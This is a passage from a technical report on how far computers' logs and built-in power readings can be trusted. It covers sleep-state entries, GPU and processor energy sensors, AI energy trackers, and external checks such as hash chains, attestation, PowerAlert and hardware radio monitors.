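| High | High | Low | The laptop slept as reported |
| High | Low | High | The hardware delayed or blocked entry |
| High | High | High | Something outside the chip drew power, the power floor is high, or both figures are wrong |
| Low | Low | High | Windows never got the system ready, perhaps because of a missing driver |

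A percentage of active time can also fail to show frequent waking. In one of Microsoft's examples, the battery drained quickly although no single component was active for more than 10 percent of the session. In a good session, most stretches of sleep last close to 32 seconds, but a chart of sleep lengths for this session showed most lasting close to 512 milliseconds. Over three hours, that means roughly 21,000 wakes instead of 340.

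If each of those wakes lasted 20 milliseconds, the chip would still spend 96 percent of the session in DRIPS, above Microsoft's 80 percent minimum for certification. If each wake also used an extra half a joule, the average draw would rise by about a watt, compared with less than 0.02 watts for 32-second stretches. A plug meter that reads once a second would show the higher average but not the separate wakes. The verifier would need a faster probe on the chip's supply lines to count them.

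### Why entries overstate

Sometimes a log records a request and the reader mistakes it for a result. The Dresden group's early idle entries, described in the previous section, are the clearest case. Microsoft's test tool can lead to the same mistake on a much longer timescale. An engineer can request 60 seconds of hibernation, but a machine that can't set a timer to wake itself from hibernation restarts and resumes as soon as it has written its memory to disk. Anyone who counted the requested time would record a minute of hibernation that never happened. Avoiding this mistake requires evidence from after the event, such as a hardware counter or, better, a drop in metered power.

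A machine can also enter hardware sleep but not stay there, without logging the interruptions. In the thread *Linux battery life tuning* on the forum of the laptop maker Framework, a user reported that hardware-sleep residency fell sharply if someone pressed keys during a ten-second test sleep. The laptop did not wake, because the kernel had a workaround for false wake signals. The ordinary record would show one unbroken suspend, but the hardware counter showed that the laptop was not in hardware sleep for much of it. The user found the problem by checking the counter after every suspend. This is one person's report about one machine, but the test would be easy to repeat with a power meter attached. Linux also keeps the IRQ number of the first wake interrupt in the latest sleep cycle, which helps to find what woke the machine but does not count the interrupts that followed.

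The word "shutdown" can overstate how much of the system stopped, because the default Windows shutdown is a partial hibernation. Microsoft's guide to power states warns driver developers that because Windows restores the kernel, drivers and services instead of starting them again, the kernel may run much longer between true restarts than it did in earlier versions. A slow memory leak in a driver can therefore persist through a week of nightly shutdowns. An administrator would be wrong to read those seven shutdowns as seven fresh starts, although the computer did power off each time. A plug meter is little help in detecting the hibernation until the next start-up, which might reveal it because restoring a saved kernel should take less time than loading a new one. To make that comparison, the verifier would need traces of both kinds of start from the same machine.

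Finally, people and programs infer a machine's state from missing log entries, as happened with the Lansweeper calendar in the first section. *Eventviewer logs show the computer*, a question a small-business manager posted on a Microsoft site, is a harder case. The event log recorded an employee's laptop as asleep from noon to 3 pm, with "System Idle" as the reason, but Slack showed a message from her at 2 pm. The manager doubted that she had used her phone, because her phone messages normally carried a label, and asked whether a sleeping computer could have sent the message.

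The log alone doesn't show whether the laptop was in low-power idle with its network still working, whether it woke without a matching entry, or whether the message came from another device after all. Slack's timestamp is useful because it comes from outside the laptop, but it shows when the message arrived, not which machine was awake. A plug meter might have shown whether the laptop was working at 2 pm. The case also shows the risk of relying on these entries, since the manager came close to judging an employee's honesty from a gap between two log lines.

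SleepStudy also leaves gaps. According to Microsoft's 2014 description, it omits sessions shorter than ten minutes and covers no more than the previous three days. Its designers rejected ordinary logging because the logging itself would have drained the battery. So a session missing from the report doesn't show whether the laptop slept or stayed awake.

### Energy estimates for office computers

Errors in sleep entries cost money when an organisation uses them to estimate energy savings. The usual method multiplies the time in each power state by the power drawn in that state. For time moved from idle to sleep, the saving is

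S = t × (P_idle − P_sleep)

where t is the time. If the machine in fact sat idle for a fraction g of the sleep that its log records, the true saving is only S × (1 − g).

Martin and Roberti (2017) used this method for a student project, *Study of Desktop Computer Energy Waste at Worcester Polytechnic Institute*. They wanted both system logs and login records from across the campus but did not get permission. For unknown reasons, the system logs on four groups of computers were unrestricted, so they could study 19 desktops. They used a program to calculate from the timestamps how long the computers spent in each state. On average, the computers were awake 92.54 percent of the time, shut down 7.45 percent and asleep 0.01 percent. They had to assume how much of the waking time was active use, and chose 25 percent as the most probable figure.

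They measured power separately, using a plug meter on three machines of each of 11 desktop models to record the energy used in ten minutes in each state. The averages were 92.9 watts under a heavy test load, 36.6 watts idle, 2.1 watts asleep and 0.5 watts off. The sleep figure is rough because the meter resolved a tenth of a watt-hour, and a computer drawing 2.1 watts uses only 0.35 watt-hours in ten minutes. This has little effect on the savings, because an error of a full watt would change the gap between idle and sleep by only 3 percent.

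A larger concern is that Martin and Roberti unplugged the mouse, keyboard and network cable so that none of them could wake the computer during the test. That was sensible for measuring how much power the computer uses while asleep, but a computer on someone's desk has all three attached and could wake during the night. Its average power over a night of supposed sleep could be well above 2.1 watts.

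The university's desktops wasted an estimated 300,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Putting idle machines to sleep after one minute would save 208,000 of these, and shutting them down after 30 minutes would save 165,000. The logs recorded almost no sleep, so overstated sleep could have had little effect on the estimate of waste. It would matter more if the university introduced the sleep policy and used the same kind of log to show that it had worked. If the computers were awake and idle for 21 percent of the time logged as sleep, the policy would save only about 165,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the same as shutting them down.

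That worry is realistic. Staff told the students that in an earlier attempt at the university, some PCs had not woken properly from sleep and needed a reboot. The project also raised the possibility that some shut down instead of sleeping. If a PC shuts down when its log says "sleep", the entry is false, but the energy estimate hardly changes because the two states differ by only 1.6 watts. A PC that stays idle has a much larger effect, at 34.5 watts.

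Klopfer, Pixley and colleagues (2019) relied more on modelling in *USB Motion Sensor Computer Energy Management System*, a commissioned report on a motion sensor that puts a computer to sleep when nobody is near it. They took a 2014 dataset on 115 university staff workstations, only 16 of which had automatic sleep enabled, and calculated what would have happened if the sensor had acted on each idle period. They assumed a power draw of 40 watts when active and 2.5 watts in standby.

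| Workstations and timer | Running time saved per day | Energy saved per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 115, 5 minutes | 880 minutes | 200.7 kWh | 73.4% |
| All 115, 30 minutes | 782 minutes | 178.3 kWh | 65.2% |
| The 16 with sleep enabled, 5 minutes | 166 minutes | 37.5 kWh | 43.9% |
| The 16 with sleep enabled, 30 minutes | 98 minutes | 22.0 kWh | 25.8% |

The figures for the 16 machines are much less certain. The margin of error on the 98 minutes is 57 percent.

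Overstated sleep makes the estimated saving too high if it occurs in the projection and too low if it occurs in the baseline. The projection assumes that the computers sleep for every minute after the sensor acts. If those in the first row failed to sleep for a tenth of the 880 minutes, the annual saving would fall from about 201 to 181 kilowatt-hours. Suppose the baseline data recorded an hour of sleep a day for each of the 16 machines when it was running at 40 watts. Correcting the error would raise the baseline for those machines from 85.4 to about 99 kilowatt-hours a year, so there would be more energy to save than the original data showed.

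Neither study tested individual sleep entries against a meter. Martin and Roberti metered each state in separate short runs, and Klopfer and colleagues assumed the power levels. Pixley's later study of 407 desktops had both logs and meter readings but was not designed to audit the logs. Few published studies compare sleep entries with metered power one event at a time, and those that do tend to cover one or two laboratory machines. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often an ordinary office PC's sleep entries are wrong.

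### Writes that a drive acknowledges and then loses

Sleep also depends on the claim that the computer has saved its data. Chappell lists Windows events for the start and end of flushing the disks, and Linux by default flushes its file systems whenever it suspends. The end of a flush shows only that the drive has acknowledged the data. Many drives first hold incoming data in fast memory that needs power, and copy it to permanent storage a little later. If a drive acknowledges a flush before finishing that copy, "saved" is an overstatement, but nobody will notice until the power fails before the copy is done.

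The direct test is to cause that failure on purpose. Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*, built a circuit that cut the power to a drive while a program was writing to it. After restoring power, they compared the drive's contents with what the program had written. They tested 15 solid-state drives from five vendors, with more than 3,000 power cuts in total.

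Thirteen of the 15 drives failed in some way. Three returned corrupted data, and three had writes that were only partly complete. One lost about a third of its data, and another stopped working altogether. The most common failure, found in eight drives, was that the stored data could not have resulted from any valid order of writes. For example, a later write might survive while an earlier one was missing. The drive had already reported the earlier write as complete, so its acknowledgement overstated what it had durably stored.

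These drives are more than a decade old, and the test was designed to provoke failures, so the result doesn't show how likely a current drive is to lose data in an ordinary power cut. The method is still a good way to check whether data reported as stored was actually stored. The tester has to read the data back through the drive under test, which would normally be a weakness, but the tester knows what the program wrote, and a drive that has lost the data can't return it.

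## How accurate are a computer's readings of its own power?

Most modern processors and AI chips report how much power they draw, and researchers have compared many of these reports with external meters. Some readings are within a few percent of the meter's. Others are off by more than half, often because of when or how software collected them.

It helps to separate the sources of error. Suppose a reading covers components that draw C watts, while the whole machine draws P watts at the wall. The reading R is then

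R = (1 + b) × C + e

Here b is a constant bias, such as that of a sensor that always reads 5 percent low, and e is a random error that varies between readings. The difference P − C is missing scope, the power of everything the reading doesn't cover. Suppose a machine draws 500 watts at the wall and its GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing) draws 300. A GPU sensor that reads 5 percent low reports 285 watts. That is 215 watts below the wall figure, of which 15 come from the sensor's bias and 200 from missing scope. Averaging many readings reduces e and calibration removes b, but neither recovers the missing scope.

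### Where the numbers come from

Intel processors keep running totals of the energy they use, through a feature called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) lists separate counters for the whole processor package, its cores, nearby components such as integrated graphics, and the attached memory. The counters update about once a millisecond and have no timestamps, so the average power for code that runs for only 10 milliseconds could be off by about a tenth because the code can start or end between updates.

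Some processors' energy counters give estimates rather than measurements. According to *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025), the first version of Intel's counters, in the Sandy Bridge processors of 2011, calculated energy from counts of events inside the chip. Intel switched to measurement with the Haswell generation. AMD's counters, introduced with its Zen processors, resemble Intel's first version. A calculated figure can be right for some kinds of program and wrong for others, depending on how well the calculation fits them.

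NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, puts a power sensor on the GPU's circuit board. On most cards, the sensor measures current with shunt resistors. Software can read the result through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, or nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on NVML.

NVML reports power in watts and, on some cards, the total energy used so far. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the energy total because the power figure is averaged over one second, which is too long to show short stretches of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre cards have an energy total but workstation and consumer cards don't. Server cards from NVIDIA's recent Blackwell generation also have it, although a query through nvidia-smi had indicated that they did not. The software in that study therefore stores the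 measurement method with every energy figure. An auditor would want the same, because a total from the card and a sum of occasional power samples can have very different errors.

Other tools combine these readings. CodeCarbon, a widely used Python package, adds up the energy used by the processor, GPU and memory while a program runs and converts the total to carbon emissions. According to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), if no reading is available, CodeCarbon assumes the chip draws half of its thermal design power, the maximum heat its cooling system has to remove. A user may therefore get an energy figure that isn't based on any power measurement.

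### What nvidia-smi measures, and when

The most thorough test of NVIDIA's sensor covers more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, wanted to know what period each reading describes. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between heavy work and rest at a chosen rhythm, then proceeded in steps:

1. They recorded how long the reading stayed the same before changing. On an A100, a data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation, it changed about every 100 milliseconds.
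2. They set the rhythm of the load to about 100 milliseconds as well. If each reading averaged the whole period, it would stay level, halfway between the high and low power. It did so on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. On the A100 it swung up and down.
3. They calculated what the readings would look like if each one averaged only the last part of the period, and searched for the length that best fitted the real readings. For the A100, the answer was 25 milliseconds.

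The A100's power reading covers only 25 percent of the time, and the power the card draws in the other 75 percent has no effect on it. The method works without an external meter because the known rhythm of the load can replace a measured trace. The researchers confirmed this on three cards that they could also meter. They had no external meter on the H100, the A100's successor, so its result depends on the fitted rhythm alone.

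| GPU and reading | New reading every | Time averaged | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 (Hopper), GPU activity | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |
| H100 (Hopper), "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| RTX 4090 (Ada), "instant" option | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| RTX 3090 (Ampere), "instant" option | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 (Ampere) | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Turing cards | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
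| V100 (Volta) and Pascal cards | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |

The 25 percent figure for the H100 applies only to the "instant" option. The default option on that card gives an average over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a processor, the "instant" reading should cover only the GPU, but Yang and colleagues found that it also rose when the processor alone was busy.

### How a regular load fools the sensor

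Suppose a GPU alternates between drawing 300 watts for 50 milliseconds and 100 watts for 50 milliseconds, so its true average is 200 watts. The sensor averages 25 milliseconds out of every 100. If those 25 milliseconds fall within the busy half, every reading is 300 watts and the energy total is 50 percent too high; if they fall within the quiet half, every reading is 100 watts and the total is 50 percent too low. With a random starting point, each of these outcomes has a 25 percent chance. In the remaining cases, the power level changes during the 25 milliseconds, and the reading falls between 100 and 300 watts.

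Taking more readings doesn't help, because they all land at the same point in the cycle. The user can't choose that point, since the sensor's timing starts when the GPU boots. If the load repeats every 101 milliseconds instead, the readings drift through the cycle and swing between 300 and 100 watts over about ten seconds. Engineers call this false pattern "aliasing". The average reading is about right over a full swing but can be badly wrong over part of one.

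The one-second average causes a different error. If a GPU idles at 100 watts and a program drives it to 400 watts for 0.2 seconds, the average has reached only 160 watts when the program ends. Adding up the readings taken during the program gives 26 joules. The program used 80, so the total is about two-thirds too low.

### The corrections and what they achieved

Yang and colleagues propose running the program at least 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, and repeating the trial four times with a random delay between trials. On cards that sample only part of the time, the user also inserts eight short pauses among the runs to shift the program relative to the sensor. In the example above, four shifts of 25 milliseconds would expose the whole cycle to the sensor, and the readings would average exactly 200 watts. Finally, the user discards the initial readings, taken while the reported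 power is still rising, and moves the rest back in time to match the work they measure.

The researchers tested this on nine programs, including image recognition and language processing, using an RTX 3090 and an A100. They compared the results with readings from a small meter between the power supply and the GPU, taken 5,000 times a second. When they ran each program once and used nvidia-smi's readings uncorrected, the average energy error was 39.27 percent. With the corrections, it fell to 4.89 percent.

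Most of the remaining error was constant bias. NVIDIA's documentation states an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the error under steady load was proportional to power, mostly within ±5 percent, and 5 percent would be 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. Yang and colleagues attribute this bias to the tolerance of the shunt resistors. They found no pattern by model or manufacturer, so each card would need its own correction. Biases that vary randomly between cards may largely cancel across thousands of GPUs, but a shared bias would not.

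The reference meter was not accurate enough to determine the size of this bias. Its current readings have a rated error of 0.5 amps, or 4 percent of the current in a 12-volt cable carrying 150 watts, so part of the apparent 5 percent bias may come from the meter. The timing errors are much larger and are not in doubt.

These corrections are more practical in a laboratory than in an audit, because a verifier usually can't ask the operator to repeat last month's job with pauses in it. Without them, part of the timing error will still average out over long jobs with an irregular rhythm, but not over short jobs or jobs that repeat in step with the sensor.

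A more recent comparison suggests the problem depends on the manufacturer. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes an open-source external meter and tests it on two workstation cards. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, the built-in power reading agreed reasonably well with the meter but missed the short dips between phases of a program. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings matched the meter closely.

### Processor counters against a power analyser

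Schöne, Ilsche and colleagues, the Dresden group whose measurements of idle cores appear earlier, tested AMD's counters in a similar way in *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021). Their server had two Zen 2 processors (EPYC 7502). An analyser measured the whole server's power with an uncertainty of 0.015 percent plus 0.0625 watts, and a separate computer stored the readings. The researchers ran each combination of program, processor speed and idle setting for ten seconds and compared the counters with the analyser over the middle eight.

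The two figures should differ, because the analyser measured the whole server and the counters only the processors. If the counters measured everything that changed with the workload, a single curve should still convert one figure into the other, but no such curve existed. Programs that did only arithmetic fell on different lines from each other. The counters also missed part of the power used by programs that worked mainly in memory, and AMD provided no separate memory counter to cover it. Schöne and colleagues concluded that AMD calculates the counter readings from a model.

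A second test changed only the data. The processors ran the same instruction throughout, but it flipped many more bits in some runs than in others. The server's power differed by 21 watts, or 7.6 percent, while the average counter readings stayed within 0.08 percent of each other. A model that counts instructions would behave this way, because their number didn't change. Very steady readings may therefore only mean that the model leaves out whatever is changing.

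Schöne and colleagues describe Intel's counters from Haswell onwards as better than Zen 2's. In the group's earlier test of Haswell processors, the sum of the package and memory counters gave a good estimate of changes in the whole system's power. Sandy Bridge, two generations older, showed the same scatter as Zen 2. All these processors are old, and published tests of later server generations against a good analyser seem to be scarce, so a verifier should not assume that a 2026 processor's counters are as accurate as Haswell's or as inaccurate as Zen 2's.

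### A server with four H100s

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) tested newer hardware. They connected a calibrated analyser to all four power supplies of a server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8480 processors and four H100 GPUs. They trained 500 small image-recognition models on one of the GPUs, adjusting each model's parameters by running it on example pictures, and compared the energy readings for each epoch (one pass through the examples).

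For single epochs, the nvidia-smi figures had a correlation of only 0.64 with the analyser's, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was low because the software often took too few readings. It was supposed to take ten a second, but in 39 percent of epochs it took ten or fewer in total, even though those epochs averaged nearly 12 seconds. All of these epochs showed low power. Without them the correlation rose to 0.95, and in a later experiment that called NVML directly it was 0.99. A verifier should therefore check the number of readings as well as their values.

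Over full training runs, even the nvidia-smi figures had a correlation of 0.99, but they were too low. The median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours, in runs with a median of 67. This is about 12 percent, but it may not all be the sensor's error. The analyser measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues had to work out the GPU's share:

P_GPU = P_total − P_CPU − P_memory − P_rest

The processor and memory figures came from Intel's own counters, so the reference was partly self-reported. P_rest, the power drawn by everything without a reading, was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts in a stress test. The researchers used 811 watts, which they describe as a good lower bound for a busy server. If the true value was higher, they subtracted too little and the GPU's reference power came out too high. The GPU drew between 146 and 305 watts in these runs, so an error of 20 to 40 watts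 in P_rest could account for the whole shortfall.

### AI energy trackers

Kocher and colleagues also compared CodeCarbon with the analyser on the same server. CodeCarbon's total was up to 10.3 percent too low. That looks fairly good given that it has no readings for fans, power supplies and circuit boards, which together drew around 800 watts.

The agreement was partly luck. CodeCarbon assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts for this server's 2,000 gigabytes. Kocher and colleagues put the memory's real draw at 12 watts, which seems low for so much memory, but the assumption was clearly far too high. The excess of about 740 watts nearly cancelled out the power that CodeCarbon had omitted. On a server with the same fans and half the memory, CodeCarbon's estimate would be about 375 watts lower. Replacing the assumed memory power with a value measured on the idle server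 reduced the largest error to 8.9 percent, and using the 811-watt figure reduced it to 6.6 percent.

A desktop machine has much less memory to provide this accidental correction. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) tested CodeCarbon 3.0.1 on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an RTX 4090. The tests covered inference, which means producing outputs from already trained models, with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's totals were consistently 20 to 30 percent too low. The paper also tested the ML Emissions Calculator's method, which multiplies running time by a fixed power for the chip, and found errors from 40 percent too low to 40 percent too high. The calculator assumed 300 watts, while the workstation drew up to 534 watts with the most demanding model.

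When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the processor alone, nearly every classifier's energy error for 1,000 images was more than ten times its error on the GPU. A likely reason is that the processor takes longer, so the power that CodeCarbon misses adds up to more energy.

Fischer tested only one machine, using a basic plug-in meter of unstated accuracy. The workstation itself photographed the meter's display and read the digits with software, so the measurement was not independent by the tests in the first section.

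*An experimental comparison of software-based power meters*, an older paper by Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues, shows why a fixed correction may fail. A server with two Intel Broadwell processors and eight V100 GPUs ran three standard scientific programs ten times each while an external meter measured its power. The software readings tracked the meter closely, with a correlation of about 0.95, but each extra watt they reported corresponded to 1.17 or 1.18 extra watts at the meter. The power the software missed therefore grew with the load, probably because of the fans and losses in the power supply. After some GPU programs ended, the meter reading stayed high for a while, presumably because the fans were still cooling the chips, but the software readings did not show this.

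Jay and colleagues also found that CodeCarbon 2.0.0 reported almost twice as much energy as other tools for the programs that ran on the processors, although it read the same Intel counters. So a CodeCarbon figure can be too low on one machine and too high on another. A report that quotes such a figure should give the CodeCarbon version, the hardware and the source of each component's reading.

### What the readings leave out

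On many AI servers, the power that component readings leave out is a larger source of error than the inaccuracy of any sensor. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) estimates this missing power on a server with two Blackwell GPUs by subtracting the GPU, processor and memory readings from the server's own reading of its total power. The remainder includes fans, voltage conversion, power supply losses, disks and the main board. This is a good way to find what the component readings omit, but all the figures come from the server, so an error in the total would end up in the remainder.

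That total can be wrong too. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) cites an earlier finding that power readings from Dell's server management system had severe aliasing, even though Dell documented an accuracy of 1 percent. In Jay's comparison, the management controller's figures were lower than the external meter's because the controller measured power after the power supply had lost some as heat.

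Some computers don't report their total power. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) checks seven interfaces that might report power or energy on the ASUS Ascent GX10, a small AI computer with a Blackwell GPU. Only NVML gave a reading, and it covered only the GPU. Standard software on this machine can't measure how much power the processor or memory draws, so a plug meter would be the simplest way to find the total.

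### Why agreement does not make telemetry independent

In all these comparisons, the people running the machines wanted accurate readings. The results show how far off a reading is likely to be when nobody has tampered with it. A verifier also needs to know how likely the same reading would be if the operator were trying to hide how much power the machine drew, and tests with honest operators can't show that.

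Yang and colleagues mention the "shunt mod", in which hobbyists bridge the shunt resistors on a graphics card so that it will exceed its power limit. Soldering an equal resistor across each shunt halves the voltage across it, so the card reports half the actual current. A card drawing 400 watts would then report about 200. NVML and every tool built on it would pass on the false figure. The readings would still have a correlation of 1 with an external meter, because correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. An operator could also falsify the readings without modifying the hardware, by altering the software that delivers them.

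Anything built on telemetry has the same weakness, including programs that classify AI work from it. For example, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) treats the built-in GPU readings as the true power when it tests a formula for predicting power, and checks those readings against wall power for two of its devices. That is sensible in a simulation study, but a verifier who used such a formula to check an operator's telemetry would first have to find out whose readings were used to calibrate it.

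A verifier's own meter can limit how far telemetry strays from the server's actual power use. If the reported components add up to more than the server draws at the wall, at least one reading is too high. Under-reporting is harder to detect, because the verifier has to allow for the power drawn by parts that have no reading. On Kocher's server, those parts drew between 783 and 941 watts. A verifier who knew only that range could miss up to 158 watts of hidden use, about half of what the GPU drew at its busiest in the single-GPU runs. To narrow the range, the verifier would have to calibrate that particular server with an outside meter, using loads that the operator did not choose.

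## What can be checked when the logging software cannot be trusted?

If an intruder or a dishonest operator controls the software that writes a log, the log can contain anything. Engineers can seal the entries so that later changes leave evidence, or they can measure something physical that the software does not control. Sealing is cheaper and more common, but it does not show whether an entry was true when it was written.

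### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number called a hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash-chained log, the program calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

h_new = H(h_previous, entry)

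Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. A toy function shows how this works: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose a laptop went to sleep at 23:00, woke at 03:10 and went back to sleep at 03:40. The chain starts from zero, with the times written as plain numbers:

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes 03:10 to 03:30 |
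|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00, sleep | 31 × 0 + 2300 | 306 | 306 |
| 03:10, wake | 31 × 306 + 310 | 823 | 843 |
| 03:40, sleep | 31 × 823 + 340 | 928 | 551 |

The edit makes half an hour awake look like ten minutes. It also changes the last hash from 928 to 551, so a verifier who received 928 that morning would notice. A forger could easily find other entries whose last hash is 928 with the toy function, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256.

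A hash chain can't reveal edits to a log if the operator holds the only copy of the hashes, because the operator can recalculate them all after an edit. The verifier therefore needs to receive the latest hash regularly. If it arrives once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. Having a copy also lets the verifier detect a missing last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

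If the laptop's software had recorded the waking as 03:30 from the start, the last hash would have been 551 and the chain would have been consistent. A hash chain can show that nobody altered an entry after the verifier received the hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it.

### Measured boot and attestation

A verifier might trust the log entries more after learning which software wrote them. In measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before running it. It sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small protected chip inside the computer. The TPM combines each new hash with the value it already holds, which forms a hash chain of programs instead of log entries.

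Attestation gives the verifier a signed copy of that result. The verifier sends the machine a random number, and the TPM signs the number together with its stored hashes, using a key that stays inside the chip. The random number shows that the signature is new. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

A protected chip can record what the machine loaded when it started. *POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) points out that such checks are static, so an intruder who takes over a running machine may leave the start-up record intact. Some processors have extensions that can attest to the machine's current state. The paper also objects that the protected chips depend on the machine they are supposed to check, and that their closed designs may contain undiscovered flaws.

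Approved software can write a false log entry even when all the hashes and signatures are correct. An attested Linux kernel would still have logged the Dresden group's processor core as idle before its power dropped. Attested NVIDIA software would still pass on the false reading from a graphics card with modified shunt resistors.

### PowerAlert

Fawaz and colleagues designed PowerAlert to check a running machine without trusting anything inside it. It is a small external box, with a Raspberry Pi 2 as the prototype, and it works like this:

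1. On a machine that the owner assumes to be clean, the box records how much current the processor draws in each stage of a check and how long each stage takes.
2. Later, at a random moment, the box generates a new checking program and sends it to the machine with a random number. The program hashes randomly chosen parts of the kernel's memory that should never change.
3. The machine pauses all other work, runs the program and returns the result. Meanwhile, a current loop around the processor's supply line gives the box 500,000 readings a second.
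4. The box compares the result with the correct one, which it can work out because it knows what the memory should contain.
5. The box checks that the current went through the expected levels in the expected order, and that each stage lasted the right time.

The fifth step guards against a compromised machine that might find some other way to produce the right answer. Any such deception needs extra computation, which takes extra time or current. An intruder also has little chance to prepare, because the box in practice never sends the same program twice.

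The test machine, which had an AMD Athlon 64 processor, drew 0.87 amps when idle, 1.36 during network traffic, 2.34 while loading the program and 1.58 while hashing, and these differences are large enough to identify each stage. Fawaz and colleagues could predict the hashing time with an average error of about 5.5 microseconds. They set the tolerance at ten times the sum of that error and the interval between readings, or about 75 microseconds. They made the programs long enough that four extra instructions in each pass through the loop would add more time than the tolerance allowed. A full run takes about 900 microseconds, so the box has to detect a run that is about 8 percent too long.

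In one recorded trace, after the researchers added instructions to the program, the current passed through the same levels but stayed longer at the second. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one old machine. The Dresden group could not resolve events shorter than 70 to 120 microseconds on their machines' 12-volt lines, so a similar check on those lines might need longer programs.

Each check reads only 2,331 bytes of a kernel of about 200 megabytes, so the chance that it includes any particular byte is about 1 in 90,000. At one check a minute, the chance that the program has read a single altered byte is about 15 percent after ten days and 50 percent after six weeks. A change spread over many bytes would show up much sooner.

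Fawaz and colleagues estimated detection rates by simulating attacks, not by testing them on real machines. The simulation covered ten days of checks at average intervals of one to three minutes, against an intruder who periodically removed all traces and then resumed. More frequent checks made detection more likely. An intruder who put stealth first had to stay inactive up to 70 percent of the time.

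PowerAlert is suited to an owner who fears a remote intruder. It assumes that the intruder may control all the software but has not changed the hardware or firmware, and that the connection between the box and the machine is secure. These assumptions fail if the operator is dishonest, because the operator has physical access to both the box and the machine. PowerAlert also examines only the fixed parts of the kernel, so an ordinary program that writes false log entries would pass every check.

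EMMA, a later attestation system for small embedded processors, uses the same idea but measures electromagnetic emissions. The emissions recorded during the check are used to confirm that the processor ran the checking code. This avoids cutting into or clamping a supply line, but the antenna has to be close to the device.

### Are the phone's radios really off?

An outside check is simpler when it only has to confirm whether one component is on or off. In *Against the Law*, Huang and Snowden proposed a monitor for journalists who need to know that their phone is not revealing their location. Huang is a hardware engineer, and Snowden is the former US intelligence contractor who leaked surveillance documents in 2013. They assume that someone has compromised the phone. The airplane-mode icon is then weak evidence that the radios are off, because software draws the icon and can display it even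 when the radios are on.

They first considered a receiver outside the phone that would pick up its transmissions. The receiver would miss a phone that quietly recorded its position and sent it later, and nearby base stations could cause false alarms. Disconnecting the antenna didn't work well either, because in their test a phone with its Wi-Fi antenna replaced by a resistor could still detect base stations in the same room.

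They decided instead to run wires from test points on the circuit board of an iPhone 6 to a battery case with its own processor and screen. They probed the board to find out what each radio's signals reveal:

- **Cellular:** Two control lines carried constant traffic while the radio was on. In airplane mode the traffic stopped completely.
- **GPS:** When active, it sends a pulse about once a second and appears to send coordinates over a data line. It also has its own power regulator, which the phone turns off when GPS is inactive.
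- **Bluetooth:** It has a simple data link to the processor, so Huang and Snowden expected that watching this link would be enough.
- **Wi-Fi:** Its power stays on in airplane mode, so voltage reveals nothing. A data line carries its settings and status, but they had not established whether Wi-Fi could look for nearby networks without using that line.

The choice of signal matters because a power probe on the Wi-Fi radio would have shown it as active whatever it was doing. Huang and Snowden found a way to hold Wi-Fi in reset from start-up, which also stopped Bluetooth from turning on and cut GPS off from the antenna it shares with Wi-Fi. But they suspected that Bluetooth and GPS stayed off only because of the phone's firmware, which an attacker might change.

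*A Hardware Privacy Monitor for iPhones* (Schneier, 2017) reports that a working prototype existed by September 2017. Boing Boing's *In an engineering paper, bunnie Huang and Ed Snowden describe a malware-resistant* (2017) quotes the design goals from Huang and Snowden's follow-up paper. The proof-of-concept module counts and logs messages on the phone's internal lines but does not inspect their contents, which would take much more capable hardware. The original proposal relied on inspecting the messages to deal with a government or manufacturer that set out to mislead the monitor, and a count would not do this.

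According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post summarising the follow-up paper, airplane mode on the iPhone 6 did not turn off GPS or Wi-Fi, and waking the screen often caused a short burst of activity on lines that should have been quiet. If so, the monitor would need to distinguish these harmless bursts from real warnings, or its users would soon ignore it.

### Is the microphone on?

A phone or laptop with its radios off can still record a conversation and send it later. Huang and Snowden's monitor does not cover microphones. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test whether a laptop's microphone is active without opening the laptop.

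Most laptops have digital microphones, which need a clock signal (a rapid, regular series of pulses) to convert sound into data. The laptop normally supplies a clock signal fast enough for recording only while the microphone is in use. Some of the signal leaks from cables and connectors as an electromagnetic field, and a small probe held against the case can pick it up. The equipment is a probe, an amplifier, a $140 software-controlled radio receiver and a Raspberry Pi.

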